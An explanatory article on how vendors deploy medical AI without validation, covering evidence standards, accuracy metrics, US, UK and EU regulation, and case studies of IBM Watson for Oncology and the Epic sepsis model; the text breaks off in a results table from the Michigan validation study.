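# How commercial pressure drives general AI products into fields where they are unvalidated

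## What it means to validate a medical AI product

A general-purpose AI product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is one that its maker offers for many kinds of tasks and did not design for any single clinical use. People have used such products in medicine since the 2010s, along with narrower tools that vendors sell as parts of a broad platform. IBM's Watson for Oncology proposed cancer treatments, software firms built note-taking tools for doctors on a general speech-recognition model, and in 2026 OpenAI opened a health section in ChatGPT. Some of these products entered care before anyone had tested them on the tasks they were meant to do.

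General AI products are sold in fields where they are unvalidated partly because a vendor can sell one product into many fields but has to pay for evidence in each one. The law also contributes, because the duty to produce evidence before sale depends largely on what a maker claims for a product, and a maker can reduce that duty by claiming very little.

The *intended use* of a product is the purpose, users and setting that its maker specifies. *Validation* is evidence that the product does a stated task well enough, for stated users, in a stated setting. *Premature deployment* is the use of a product in real care before there is evidence of how well it does the task under comparable conditions. Nobody can therefore validate a general-purpose product as a whole. A model that summarises discharge letters reliably may still be untested for giving advice on chest pain. If so, a hospital that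 moves it to that task has no evidence that it does the task well enough.

### The ladder of evidence

Suppose a hospital wants a general language model to flag emergency patients who may have a blood clot in the lung. The hospital could test the model in several ways, which can be roughly ranked by cost and by how closely they resemble real care.

The lowest level of evidence is an exam or benchmark score. The model answers a fixed set of questions, often multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and a program compares the answers with a key. The test is cheap to run and the same for every model, so a vendor can quote the result on launch day. It shows that the model can produce the right answer after somebody else has picked out the relevant details and listed the candidate diagnoses, which nobody has done when a patient arrives at an emergency department. A score may also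 be too high because the questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data.

Written test cases come closer to the job. Clinicians describe imaginary patients, agree on the right advice and grade the model's replies. The cases can include dangerous presentations that a clinic might see once in several years, and clinicians can change one detail, such as the patient's sex, to see whether the advice changes. But whoever writes a case has already done the doctor's work of asking questions. Real patients leave things out and misread answers. Digital Health Insights, a health-technology news site, cites research suggesting that language models may identify conditions well while people struggle to understand the replies. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate how well the model and its user do together.

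In a retrospective test, the hospital runs the model on records of past patients whose diagnoses are already known. The input is now real, with its abbreviations, gaps and contradictions. But the records can also give away the diagnosis, a problem called leakage. If a record contains an order for a lung scan, the model can predict a lung clot from the doctor's suspicion. A model that relies on such clues will be of little use in the hours before the doctor suspects anything, which is when the hospital wants the warning. Because nobody acted on the model's output, the test also cannot show whether using the model would have helped patients.

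External validation means a test on patients or sites that played no part in building the product. The test can again use old records. A tool can do well at the hospital that supplied its training data and badly at another where patients are older or staff record symptoms differently. A good external result shows that the tested version of the product stayed accurate at that site. The limit to one version is a problem for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. In a briefing for its advisers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that such products can give different outputs for the same input and often rely on models that change rapidly.

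A silent trial runs the tool on live cases while hiding its output from clinicians. The hospital can find problems that do not appear in stored records, such as laboratory values that reach the software two hours late or more alerts than any ward could handle. Because no one acts on the output, the trial poses little risk to patients, but it also does not show how doctors would respond to the tool.

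Validating a medical AI product takes a prospective study, in which clinicians use the tool and researchers track what happens according to a plan they set in advance. Such a study can reveal automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions, as well as the opposite habit of dismissing every alert. But if researchers only compare results from before and after the tool arrived, they cannot separate its effect from that of other changes, such as a new head nurse or a mild winter.

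A randomised trial assigns the tool to patients, clinicians or clinics by chance, so the tool very probably caused any difference in outcomes that is too large for chance to explain. Trials are slow and expensive, all but the largest may miss rare harms, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. The results also may not apply in other settings. For example, a benefit found in clinics with few doctors may disappear in a teaching hospital.

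Not every product needs the strongest evidence, and a tool that drafts appointment reminders hardly needs a randomised trial. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes how the agency would grade risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. The evidence the FDA expects could rise with the risk. Because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test, the agency is also considering a "competency-based assessment", which MedTech Dive reports borrows from the way physicians face exams, supervision and public reporting. The review before sale would then include benchmarks and some clinical confirmation. According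 to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the assessment would cover the user-facing device as deployed, not the model alone. A vendor therefore could not rely on the underlying model's exam score alone.

### Measures of accuracy

Most tests of a warning tool sort patients into four groups. True positives (TP) have the condition and the tool flags them, while false negatives (FN) have it but the tool misses them. False positives (FP) don't have the condition but the tool flags them anyway, and true negatives (TN) don't have it and aren't flagged. The common measures are ratios of the number of patients in these groups.

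| Measure | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the patients who have the condition, the share that the tool flags |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Of the patients who do not have it, the share that the tool leaves alone |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the patients the tool flags, the share who have the condition |
| AUC (area under the curve) | P(score of an ill patient > score of a well patient), counting ties as half | The chance that the tool ranks a random ill patient above a random well one |
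| Concordance | Cases where tool and doctors agree / all cases compared | How often the tool recommends what the doctors recommended |

Sensitivity and PPV are easy to confuse, and the difference matters a great deal on a ward. PPV depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested (its prevalence):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

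In a clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have a clot, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag 160 of them and 80 patients without a clot, so two flags in three would be right. In an emergency department where 50 of 1,000 patients have a clot, the same tool would flag 40 of them and 95 patients without one, so only about three flags in ten would be right. This is one reason to test a tool where it will be used. US hospitals later learned this by using a sepsis model from the records company Epic on real patients.

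Many tools give each patient a score, and the hospital chooses the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 − specificity) for every possible threshold. It is 1 for a perfect ranking of patients and 0.5 for a random one. Vendors like the AUC because it sums up a tool in one number, but it covers all thresholds and a hospital uses only one. The AUC also does not depend on prevalence, so a tool with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

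Concordance, or how often a tool's advice matches doctors' choices, is a weaker kind of measure. It requires only a record of those choices, not outcome data, so it is easier to use for treatment advice, where the right answer may take years to emerge. Its main weakness is that a tool can score well by copying the doctors' mistakes and lose points by improving on their choices. The result also depends on which doctors serve as the standard and how generously the researchers define a match. If the tool lists several acceptable treatments and a match with any of them counts, agreement rises without the advice getting better.

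None of these measures fits free text very well. When the output is a clinical note, reviewers instead count hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source or in fact) and omissions (important information in the source that is missing from the note).

### The US line between devices and exempt software

In the United States, how strong a maker's evidence must be before it can sell a product depends first on whether the product is a medical device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. High-risk devices need approval based on evidence about the device itself. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker has to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. A retrospective test is often enough for software, so even a regulated product may be sold without a trial.

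Much software never gets that far. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a device, provided that it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
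3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026). Software that advises patients or their carers rather than professionals meets the definition of a device. So does software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, because a doctor in a hurry cannot check its reasoning. Software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape enforcement, unless the estimate is for the next 24 hours.

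The January revision loosened one condition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the previous guidance, from 2022, required software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now exercises enforcement discretion over software that offers only one, where only one option is clinically appropriate, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that gives a doctor a likely diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, which is close to what many doctors might ask of a general chatbot. The agency made the changes without seeking public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for revisions of this size. Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote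 innovation".

For exempt software, the fourth condition takes the place of a regulator's review. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, on what data and with what results. In one of its examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool remains a device because its maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, or say whether the development and validation data were independent or which variables drove a recommendation. This demand for disclosure is sensible, but it leaves the doctor to judge the evidence. It also works poorly for large language models, because no one can trace their answers step by step, as one might with a rule taken from a guideline.

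Wellness products have a separate exemption. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January, states that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products whose makers offer them only for a healthy lifestyle. A maker may say that an app tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety, but not that the app treats an anxiety disorder. A product loses the exemption if its labelling, advertising, interface or functionality includes treatment guidance or diagnostic thresholds. The FDA also states that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature gives personal wellness recommendations, and the company told MedTech Dive that it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

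A day after revising both documents, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The 2017 guidance asked makers to show that the software's output has a valid link to the condition, that the software computes the output correctly, and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. The decision-support guidance of 29 January still refers developers to a copy of the withdrawn guidance on the website of an international regulators' forum.

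Generative AI has no settled rules yet. By the time the FDA published its August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. On the paper's web page, the agency stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. The FDA asked, among other things, whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Covington notes that the agency offered no further view on which generative functions count as devices.

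### Registration in the UK and the AI Act in the EU

In Britain, a manufacturer must register a medical device with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) before selling it. Registration lists the device but does not approve it. An independent body must first certify devices in the higher risk classes. In the lowest class, where the rules have long placed much medical software, the manufacturer itself declares that the device meets the requirements. In practice this is close to self-attestation, where a vendor signs a statement that it meets a requirement and the statement is accepted without proof. NHS England adds conditions for AI scribes, which record consultations and draft the notes.

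A national commission on AI in healthcare received 761 responses to its call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the present regulatory framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, but the margin is wide. In September 2026 the commission proposed stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and staged authorisation for new AI models, which Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares to the plates on a learner driver's car. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026), but it has yet to put them into effect.

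In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation generally requires software that informs diagnosis or treatment to have a clinical evaluation and a certificate from an independent body. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need such a certificate and systems for triaging emergency patients. Providers must manage risks, control the quality of their training and test data, keep logs and technical documentation, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate enough for their intended purpose. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

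### A chatbot with a disclaimer

When a vendor's terms of use state that a general chatbot is not for diagnosis or treatment, the vendor is disclaiming the intention that the US definition of a device depends on, which covers things intended for use in diagnosis or treatment. British and EU device law also starts from the purpose that the manufacturer gives in its labels, instructions and promotional material. If that purpose is not medical, there is no device to register in Britain or certify in the EU, and the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices do not apply. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and, for the most capable models, the assessment of systemic risks, but none of these duties requires evidence of performance on a clinical task.

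People use the chatbot for medicine anyway. Digital Health Insights reports that, according to OpenAI, 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Microsoft counts 50 million consumer health questions a day across its Copilot products.

A disclaimer does not settle whether software is legally a medical device. The FDA looks at advertising and functionality as well as labels when it applies its wellness policy, and it treats software that gives recommendations to patients as a device. By that standard, a chatbot that tells a user whether to go to hospital looks much like a device. But MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. One argument for restraint is that a chatbot answers questions on everything, as a search engine or a library does, so a strict rule could turn every such product into a medical device because some users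 ask about their health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, nonetheless told MedTech Dive that she considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of them whether or not their makers market them for health.

If the vendor does not have to provide evidence, testing is left to whoever uses the product clinically. The AI Act explicitly transfers the provider's duties, once these apply, to an organisation that repurposes a general system for a high-risk use. Large academic hospitals can do some of the testing, and Owens said that New York University and its peers do. Small clinics usually cannot, and patients at home have no means of doing so. Vendors also have reason to keep their products outside device regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at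 the firm Honigman, said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are keeping to functions that trigger no device rules until the FDA clarifies what it needs.

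## IBM Watson for Oncology

In 2011 Watson, an IBM computer system that answered questions in ordinary English, beat two former champions on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It searched a large store of text for possible answers and ranked them by how well the text supported each one. IBM then sold products under the Watson name in industries from banking to manufacturing, and cancer care became one of the most prominent. In 2012 IBM joined doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to build a system to advise other hospitals on treatment. IBM began selling it, as Watson for Oncology, about two years later.

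Watson for Oncology had one clinical use, so it is not a pure example of a general-purpose product. But IBM sold it on the reputation of the broader Watson brand, which came from Jeopardy!, a quiz show in which every question has a known answer. Cancer treatment recommendations are harder to check, because two good oncologists may recommend different treatments for the same patient, and it can take years to learn which was right, if it ever becomes clear.

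IBM's blog described Watson for Oncology as a system that takes in a patient's data and gives the doctor a ranked list of treatments, with a rationale and supporting evidence for each. The fullest outside account is Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the health-news site STAT. STAT's reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and quoted an IBM sales representative who said Watson could find "even new approaches" to cancer care, which it could not do.

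### How the system arrived at its advice

For each type of cancer, doctors from Memorial Sloan Kettering met IBM engineers and worked through the kinds of patients an oncologist might see. They decided which treatments Watson should show in green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). In later sessions the team was to reinforce these choices with cases from the hospital. About two dozen doctors trained Watson, and after nearly six years of work it covered seven types of cancer. The training was based on which treatments these doctors preferred, not on whether the patients who received them lived longer.

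STAT watched one of the sessions, in which doctors discussed patients whose bladder cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. Tim Donahue, a surgeon, said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The group considered more chemotherapy combined with radiation, but the evidence for that was also thin. Marisa Kollmeier, a radiation oncologist, said that without evidence they could not know whether a treatment belonged in green, but they had to pick a colour anyway. An oncologist abroad would later see the same green whether the doctors had guessed or the treatment had done well in large trials.

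Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's lead trainers, called its reliance on one New York hospital's expertise "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that where no trials exist, the experience of a large cancer centre is the next best guide, and that doctors who rarely see a certain cancer should be able to draw on it. This is a good argument for a second opinion from one hospital, but some customers thought the advice came from a much wider group of doctors. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told STAT that patients were getting "a worldwide consultation", and the head of a New Jersey hospital group believed that the system drew on how doctors around the world treat colon cancer.

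IBM did little to correct them. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran its Watson Health division, told STAT that "the sheer amount of data" removed any bias from the hospital's involvement. IBM later said she was speaking about Watson in general. Her answer may have been true of another Watson product, but it was false of Watson for Oncology, which hospitals were using to treat cancer.

Watson displayed studies beside each recommendation, but it found them through a separate literature search, while the recommendation came from its training. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, sometimes entered a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and Watson recommended a taxane, a chemotherapy drug he normally used only when the cancer had spread there. The supporting study covered patients whose cancer had reached the nodes, and the system could not explain why it had recommended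 the drug for this patient. US law now exempts some software from device rules if doctors can independently review the basis of its advice. Kang's case shows that a list of citations can appear to provide that basis when it does not.

### The business behind the sales

When STAT published its investigation, IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row. Even the division built around Watson, which IBM presented as its future, had just had lower quarterly revenue than a year earlier. IBM employed 7,000 people in Watson Health and expected health care to become a $200 billion market over the next several years. Of the markets it was pursuing, it expected only financial services to be larger, at $300 billion.

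Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson for Oncology, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and some also paid for consultants and for linking the system to their medical records. More than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use it. Only two were in the United States, and IBM did more business in India and Southeast Asia.

The fees were small for a company of IBM's size. By 2018 IBM was claiming 230 hospitals and more than 84,000 patients, according to Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised*, a case summary that draws on press reports. At the top rate for every patient, IBM would have earned about $84 million over several years, while its analytics business was worth $20 billion by its own account. The oncology product was therefore probably more valuable to IBM as a demonstration that Watson could handle the hardest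 kind of professional work than as a source of revenue. A vendor in that position benefits a good deal from having customer hospitals on five continents, whether or not the product improves patient care.

IBM had sold the system for three years without any independent study of whether it helped doctors or patients. The existing studies were conference abstracts, and all but one came from a paying customer, had IBM staff among the authors, or both. IBM replied that its work with researchers had produced data for industry meetings and peer-reviewed journals, and that specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated the system before its release. But that hospital's doctors had trained the system, so their approval could not show how it would perform elsewhere.

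Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who has written a book on medical AI, told STAT that IBM had little commercial reason to run a trial. Regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require one, and hospitals were already buying the product. A good result would have won IBM few extra sales, but a marginal one would have been "really bad news to the whole IBM". STAT concluded that IBM had rushed the product's release to prop up its revenue. The figures establish a motive, and Choi's reasoning is plausible, but he was an outsider, and no document or witness in the investigation shows an executive turning down a trial for this reason.

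### The MD Anderson project and its audit

IBM's other early cancer project was never used to treat patients. In June 2012 the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston signed a contract with IBM for the Oncology Expert Advisor, a system separate from Watson for Oncology that was meant to bring the expertise of MD Anderson's doctors to oncologists elsewhere. The project started with one group of leukaemia patients, then expanded to five more types of leukaemia and later to lung cancer. MD Anderson and IBM extended the contract 12 times, according to the trade magazine CIO. IBM ended its support in September 2016, by which time the hospital had spent $62.1 million. About $39 million of this went to IBM and nearly $23 million to the consultants PwC.

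The university's auditors then examined the project's purchasing. Their report, "UTMDACC Procurement Special Review", is dated 31 January 2017 and appears in the University of Texas System's *Annual Audit Report* (2017). The auditors found that MD Anderson had awarded most of the agreements without competition and had paid invoices whether or not the contractor had delivered the services. The hospital had also set some fees just below the level that required approval from the university's board, as Ars Technica reported.

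Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project, rejected much of this in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She said the contractors had delivered, though not exactly what the contract had specified 18 months earlier, because the project was an experiment and its goals changed. The university's chancellor partly agreed with her about the changing goals, but said the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised ones.

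The auditors wrote that their report should not be read as an opinion on the system's science or functions, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately, though people often cite it as proof that Watson failed. Hospital staff did, however, tell the auditors that an internal pilot in lung cancer had reached an accuracy "near 90 percent", but that the system needed significant updating before anyone could test it further. MD Anderson had meanwhile moved to medical-records software from Epic, and nobody had connected the system to it. The auditors also quoted the agreement with IBM then in force, which described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and barred its use on patients except for testing.

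*IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* reproduces a statement in which IBM wrote that Watson had achieved 90% accuracy "as reported in the state's finding". The auditors had not made that finding; they were repeating what staff had told them about an internal pilot. IBM also told the Wall Street Journal that the hospital could probably have taken the pilot forward, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. That is hard to reconcile with the wording of IBM's own agreement, unless IBM meant after more work.

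The contract gave IBM a financial reason to want the system used. Dinsmore's *More Trainwreck Thoughts* quotes a clause under which IBM would receive about a third of the value MD Anderson derived from a fully operational system, and at least $450,000 a month. The hospital never put the system into operation. It spent a great deal of money before it knew whether the product would fit its records or whether anyone elsewhere would use it, but it did not treat any patients on untested advice. The case is much stronger evidence about buying AI than about the quality of Watson's recommendations.

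### The Copenhagen test

In 2017, oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, Denmark's leading hospital, tested Watson for Oncology on 31 virtual patients. They entered 17 pieces of information about each patient and compared the output with the treatments they would have chosen themselves. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) draws on interviews with people involved in the pilot. One doctor said that the advice matched the doctors' choices completely in a third of cases, was acceptable but not quite what they would have done in another third, and was "seriously flawed" in the rest.

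STAT reported an agreement rate of about 33%, while The Copenhagen Post's *Computer system could kill rather than cure, doctors warn* (2017) reported that at least a third of the suggestions were completely wrong. Both figures are consistent with the doctor's account. The hospital could have announced a rate of about 65% from the same 31 cases by counting partial matches as agreement.

The sample was small, so if 10 of the 31 recommendations matched fully, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 19% to 50%. Some of the disagreement reflected different habits rather than errors. Watson followed American guidelines and gave weight to American studies, some of which the Danish doctors discounted because they had more trust in research based on the Nordic countries' national cancer registries. But different guidelines cannot explain the worst result. Leif Panduro Jensen, who ran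 the centre that includes the oncology department, said Watson had suggested drugs that a patient must never receive again because they would be fatal.

The hospital did not buy the system. Jensen told The Copenhagen Post that his team had proposed giving Watson continuous access to the newest European methods and then testing it again, but that this "didn't seem to fit in with their development plans at the time". He remained convinced that Watson or something like it was the future of the field. Rigshospitalet differed from Houston mainly in that it tested a finished product on the kind of patients it treats before committing, and it found the problems without exposing anyone to them.

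### Higher agreement elsewhere

Manipal, a hospital group in India, reported far better figures. Watson's advice matched that of its doctors in 96.4% of 112 lung cancer cases, 92.7% of 124 rectal cancer cases and 81% of 126 colon cancer cases, according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. IBM presented these results at the 2017 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. Several South Korean hospitals, however, found agreement of only about 40%.

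Concordance is weak evidence, and Watson's ranged from 33% to 96% partly because hospitals in different countries varied in how closely they already followed American practice. A cancer specialist in Taipei expected Watson's advice to be useful in Taiwan because doctors there use the same guidelines as American doctors, although they often give lower doses. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

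The way researchers counted matches also affected the results. An earlier Manipal study of 638 breast cancer cases reported 90% agreement overall, but only 45% for cancers that had spread and 35% for HER2-negative tumours, which don't have an excess of a growth-promoting protein. Most breast cancers are HER2-negative, so the 90% and 35% figures almost certainly use different definitions of a match. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reported that Andrew Norden, then IBM's deputy chief health officer, nonetheless took the 90% as validation that the system was useful.

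The peer-reviewed paper *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2018), co-written by Norden, reported 93% agreement between Watson and doctors at Manipal. But Enrico Coiera, a health-informatics researcher quoted by Tupasela and Di Nucci, noted that the study had left out many patients. The researchers had also calculated agreement twice, which let the doctors change their preferred treatment in between. Results from different hospitals were hard to compare because IBM kept releasing new versions of Watson without publishing what had changed, and many studies did not state which version they had used.

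The high figures still suggest that in some hospitals Watson could reproduce a specialist panel's usual choice within seconds. Manipal's panel of 20 doctors typically took a week over its cases and had time for only one in six, so a quick check on the rest might have been worth paying for. But pharmaphorum's *Studies show IBM Watson reaches mostly same cancer decisions as doctors* pointed out at the time that the data did not show the system improving anyone's decisions.

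### The internal documents of 2018

In July 2018 STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations from Watson. Many journalists took up the story, including Bonnington in *IBM Watson recommended ‘unsafe’ cancer treatments, according to internal documents*. The IBM documents also described training Watson on patients that doctors had invented instead of on real ones. Invented cases let doctors pass on their preferences quickly, but they tend to leave out complications that real patients often have, such as a second illness or a past bad reaction to a drug, which can make a standard treatment dangerous.

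The documents were written inside IBM, so it appeared that people at the company had known of unsafe output while IBM was selling the system around the world. Earlier criticism had come from customers and outsiders, and IBM could attribute it to local differences in practice.

None of these reports identified a patient whom the advice had harmed. This is only modestly reassuring, since no study tracked patients' outcomes. In most hospitals, though, an oncologist read the recommendation before anyone acted on it, and many of those doctors treated Watson as background reading. For a 73-year-old lung cancer patient at Jupiter, STAT saw the system recommend a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already chosen.

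IBM defended the product by saying that it kept improving. In a statement to Fortune (2018), the company said it had learned from clients' feedback and new evidence, and had issued 11 software releases in the previous year, which added national guidelines for several cancers. These additions partly addressed the Danish complaint. But after each release, a hospital that had tested an earlier version could not be sure that its results still held.

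Opinions differed on how serious the failure was. Two analysts at Advisory Board (2018), a health-care research firm, saw it as an old problem in AI, "over-marketing and premature deployment". Selanikio, in *The Shaming of Watson*, defended the system as a useful tool that was improving every year, and blamed the hype for the disappointment. Both views can be right. Doctors at Gil Medical Center in South Korea valued the packets of options and articles that Watson prepared for patients, and found that its data helped junior doctors challenge their seniors. Those strengths would have made Watson a respectable literature assistant, but IBM sold it as a treatment adviser and had no good evidence for that use from most of its markets.

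### Norden's parachute

Norden, who left IBM in August 2017, told STAT that the company should not have had to run a clinical trial before selling Watson. He said that much of accepted medicine has never been tested in a randomised trial, and that nobody has run one on parachutes for paratroopers, because their value is obvious. He thought the value of using the best information in a medical decision was obvious too.

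A parachute needs no trial because nearly everyone who jumps from a plane without one dies, nearly everyone who jumps with one survives, and the result is clear within minutes. Most of Watson's patients already had an oncologist, so the system could change their treatment only where its advice differed from the doctor's plan, and the change could help or harm them. In one such case in Copenhagen, Watson suggested a drug that could have killed the patient. A trial is needed to find out whether the advice helps on balance, especially in cancer, where the difference between two treatments may be a few months of life and take years to show. Norden is surely right that the best information helps doctors, but whether Watson supplied it was the point in dispute.

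He could have made the better argument that the results of a three-year trial might apply to advice nobody would still give. According to Mark Kris, the lead trainer at Memorial Sloan Kettering, treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a single conference presentation. Any product that changes quickly has this problem. It is a reason not to rely on one large trial, but a hospital can repeat a test on a few dozen cases after every major release.

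The parachute comparison comes closest to holding at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists and whose general doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. A patient there may well have been better off with a New York specialist's preferences than with the judgement of a doctor who had little or no cancer training. But such a hospital is also the least able to catch a dangerous suggestion, and its patients differ most from the affluent New Yorkers whose doctors trained the system. Norden himself told STAT that no computing system was ready to be "let out into the world without a measure of expert human oversight". By that standard, IBM most needed evidence at UB Songdo, where a trial against ordinary local care would also have had the best chance of showing a large benefit.

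Unlike Norden, Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, held that a company should have to prove safety and efficacy before selling such a system. That requirement may be too strict for software that only retrieves articles, but some proof from outside the hospital that trained it seems a reasonable minimum for a product that ranks cancer treatments. The Danish test suggests that a hospital can get initial evidence from 31 cases.

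### The sale of Watson Health

In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for an undisclosed price. The buyer turned them into a new company called Merative. In its announcement, IBM listed the insurance-claims database MarketScan, the drug reference Micromedex, and imaging software among the products in the sale, but did not mention Watson for Oncology. IBM had acquired MarketScan and Micromedex in 2016 when it bought Truven, a health-data company, for $2.6 billion.

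## The Epic sepsis model

IBM had to sell Watson for Oncology one hospital at a time, and some customers paid extra to connect it to their medical records. Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, could skip both steps because its sepsis model came inside software that hospitals already ran. The Epic Sepsis Model only warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, so it is not a general-purpose product, but it reached hospitals as part of a broad platform before anyone outside the company had properly tested it. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a University of Michigan news release, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model. Epic offered about 20 predictive algorithms, and MIDAS's *Dr. Singh and Collaborators Find Private Health Prediction Model Performing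 Poorly*, from the same university, found no credible independent test of any of them before 2021.

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gave hospitals another reason to want a warning tool.

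### How the model raises an alert

Epic released the first version in 2018. The company had built it from the records of more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. The model is a penalised logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns items from a patient's record into an estimate of risk:

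risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an item in the record, such as an order for antibiotics, and each b is a weight learned from past patients. The penalty keeps the weights small, so the model is less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training data. Every hospital received the same weights.

The software recalculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, every 15 to 20 minutes during a patient's stay. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, chose 6, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

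### The Michigan test

Michigan Medicine had a licence for the model, and Epic told customers that it was highly accurate. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who chaired the health system's machine learning committee, noticed that no independent evidence supported this claim. Singh, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers ran an external validation on old records and published it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021.

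Researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The Epic model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of a random ranking. Epic's information sheet lists an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

At a threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18% of the total) and missed 1,709 of the stays with sepsis. The rest of the counts follow by subtraction:

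| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

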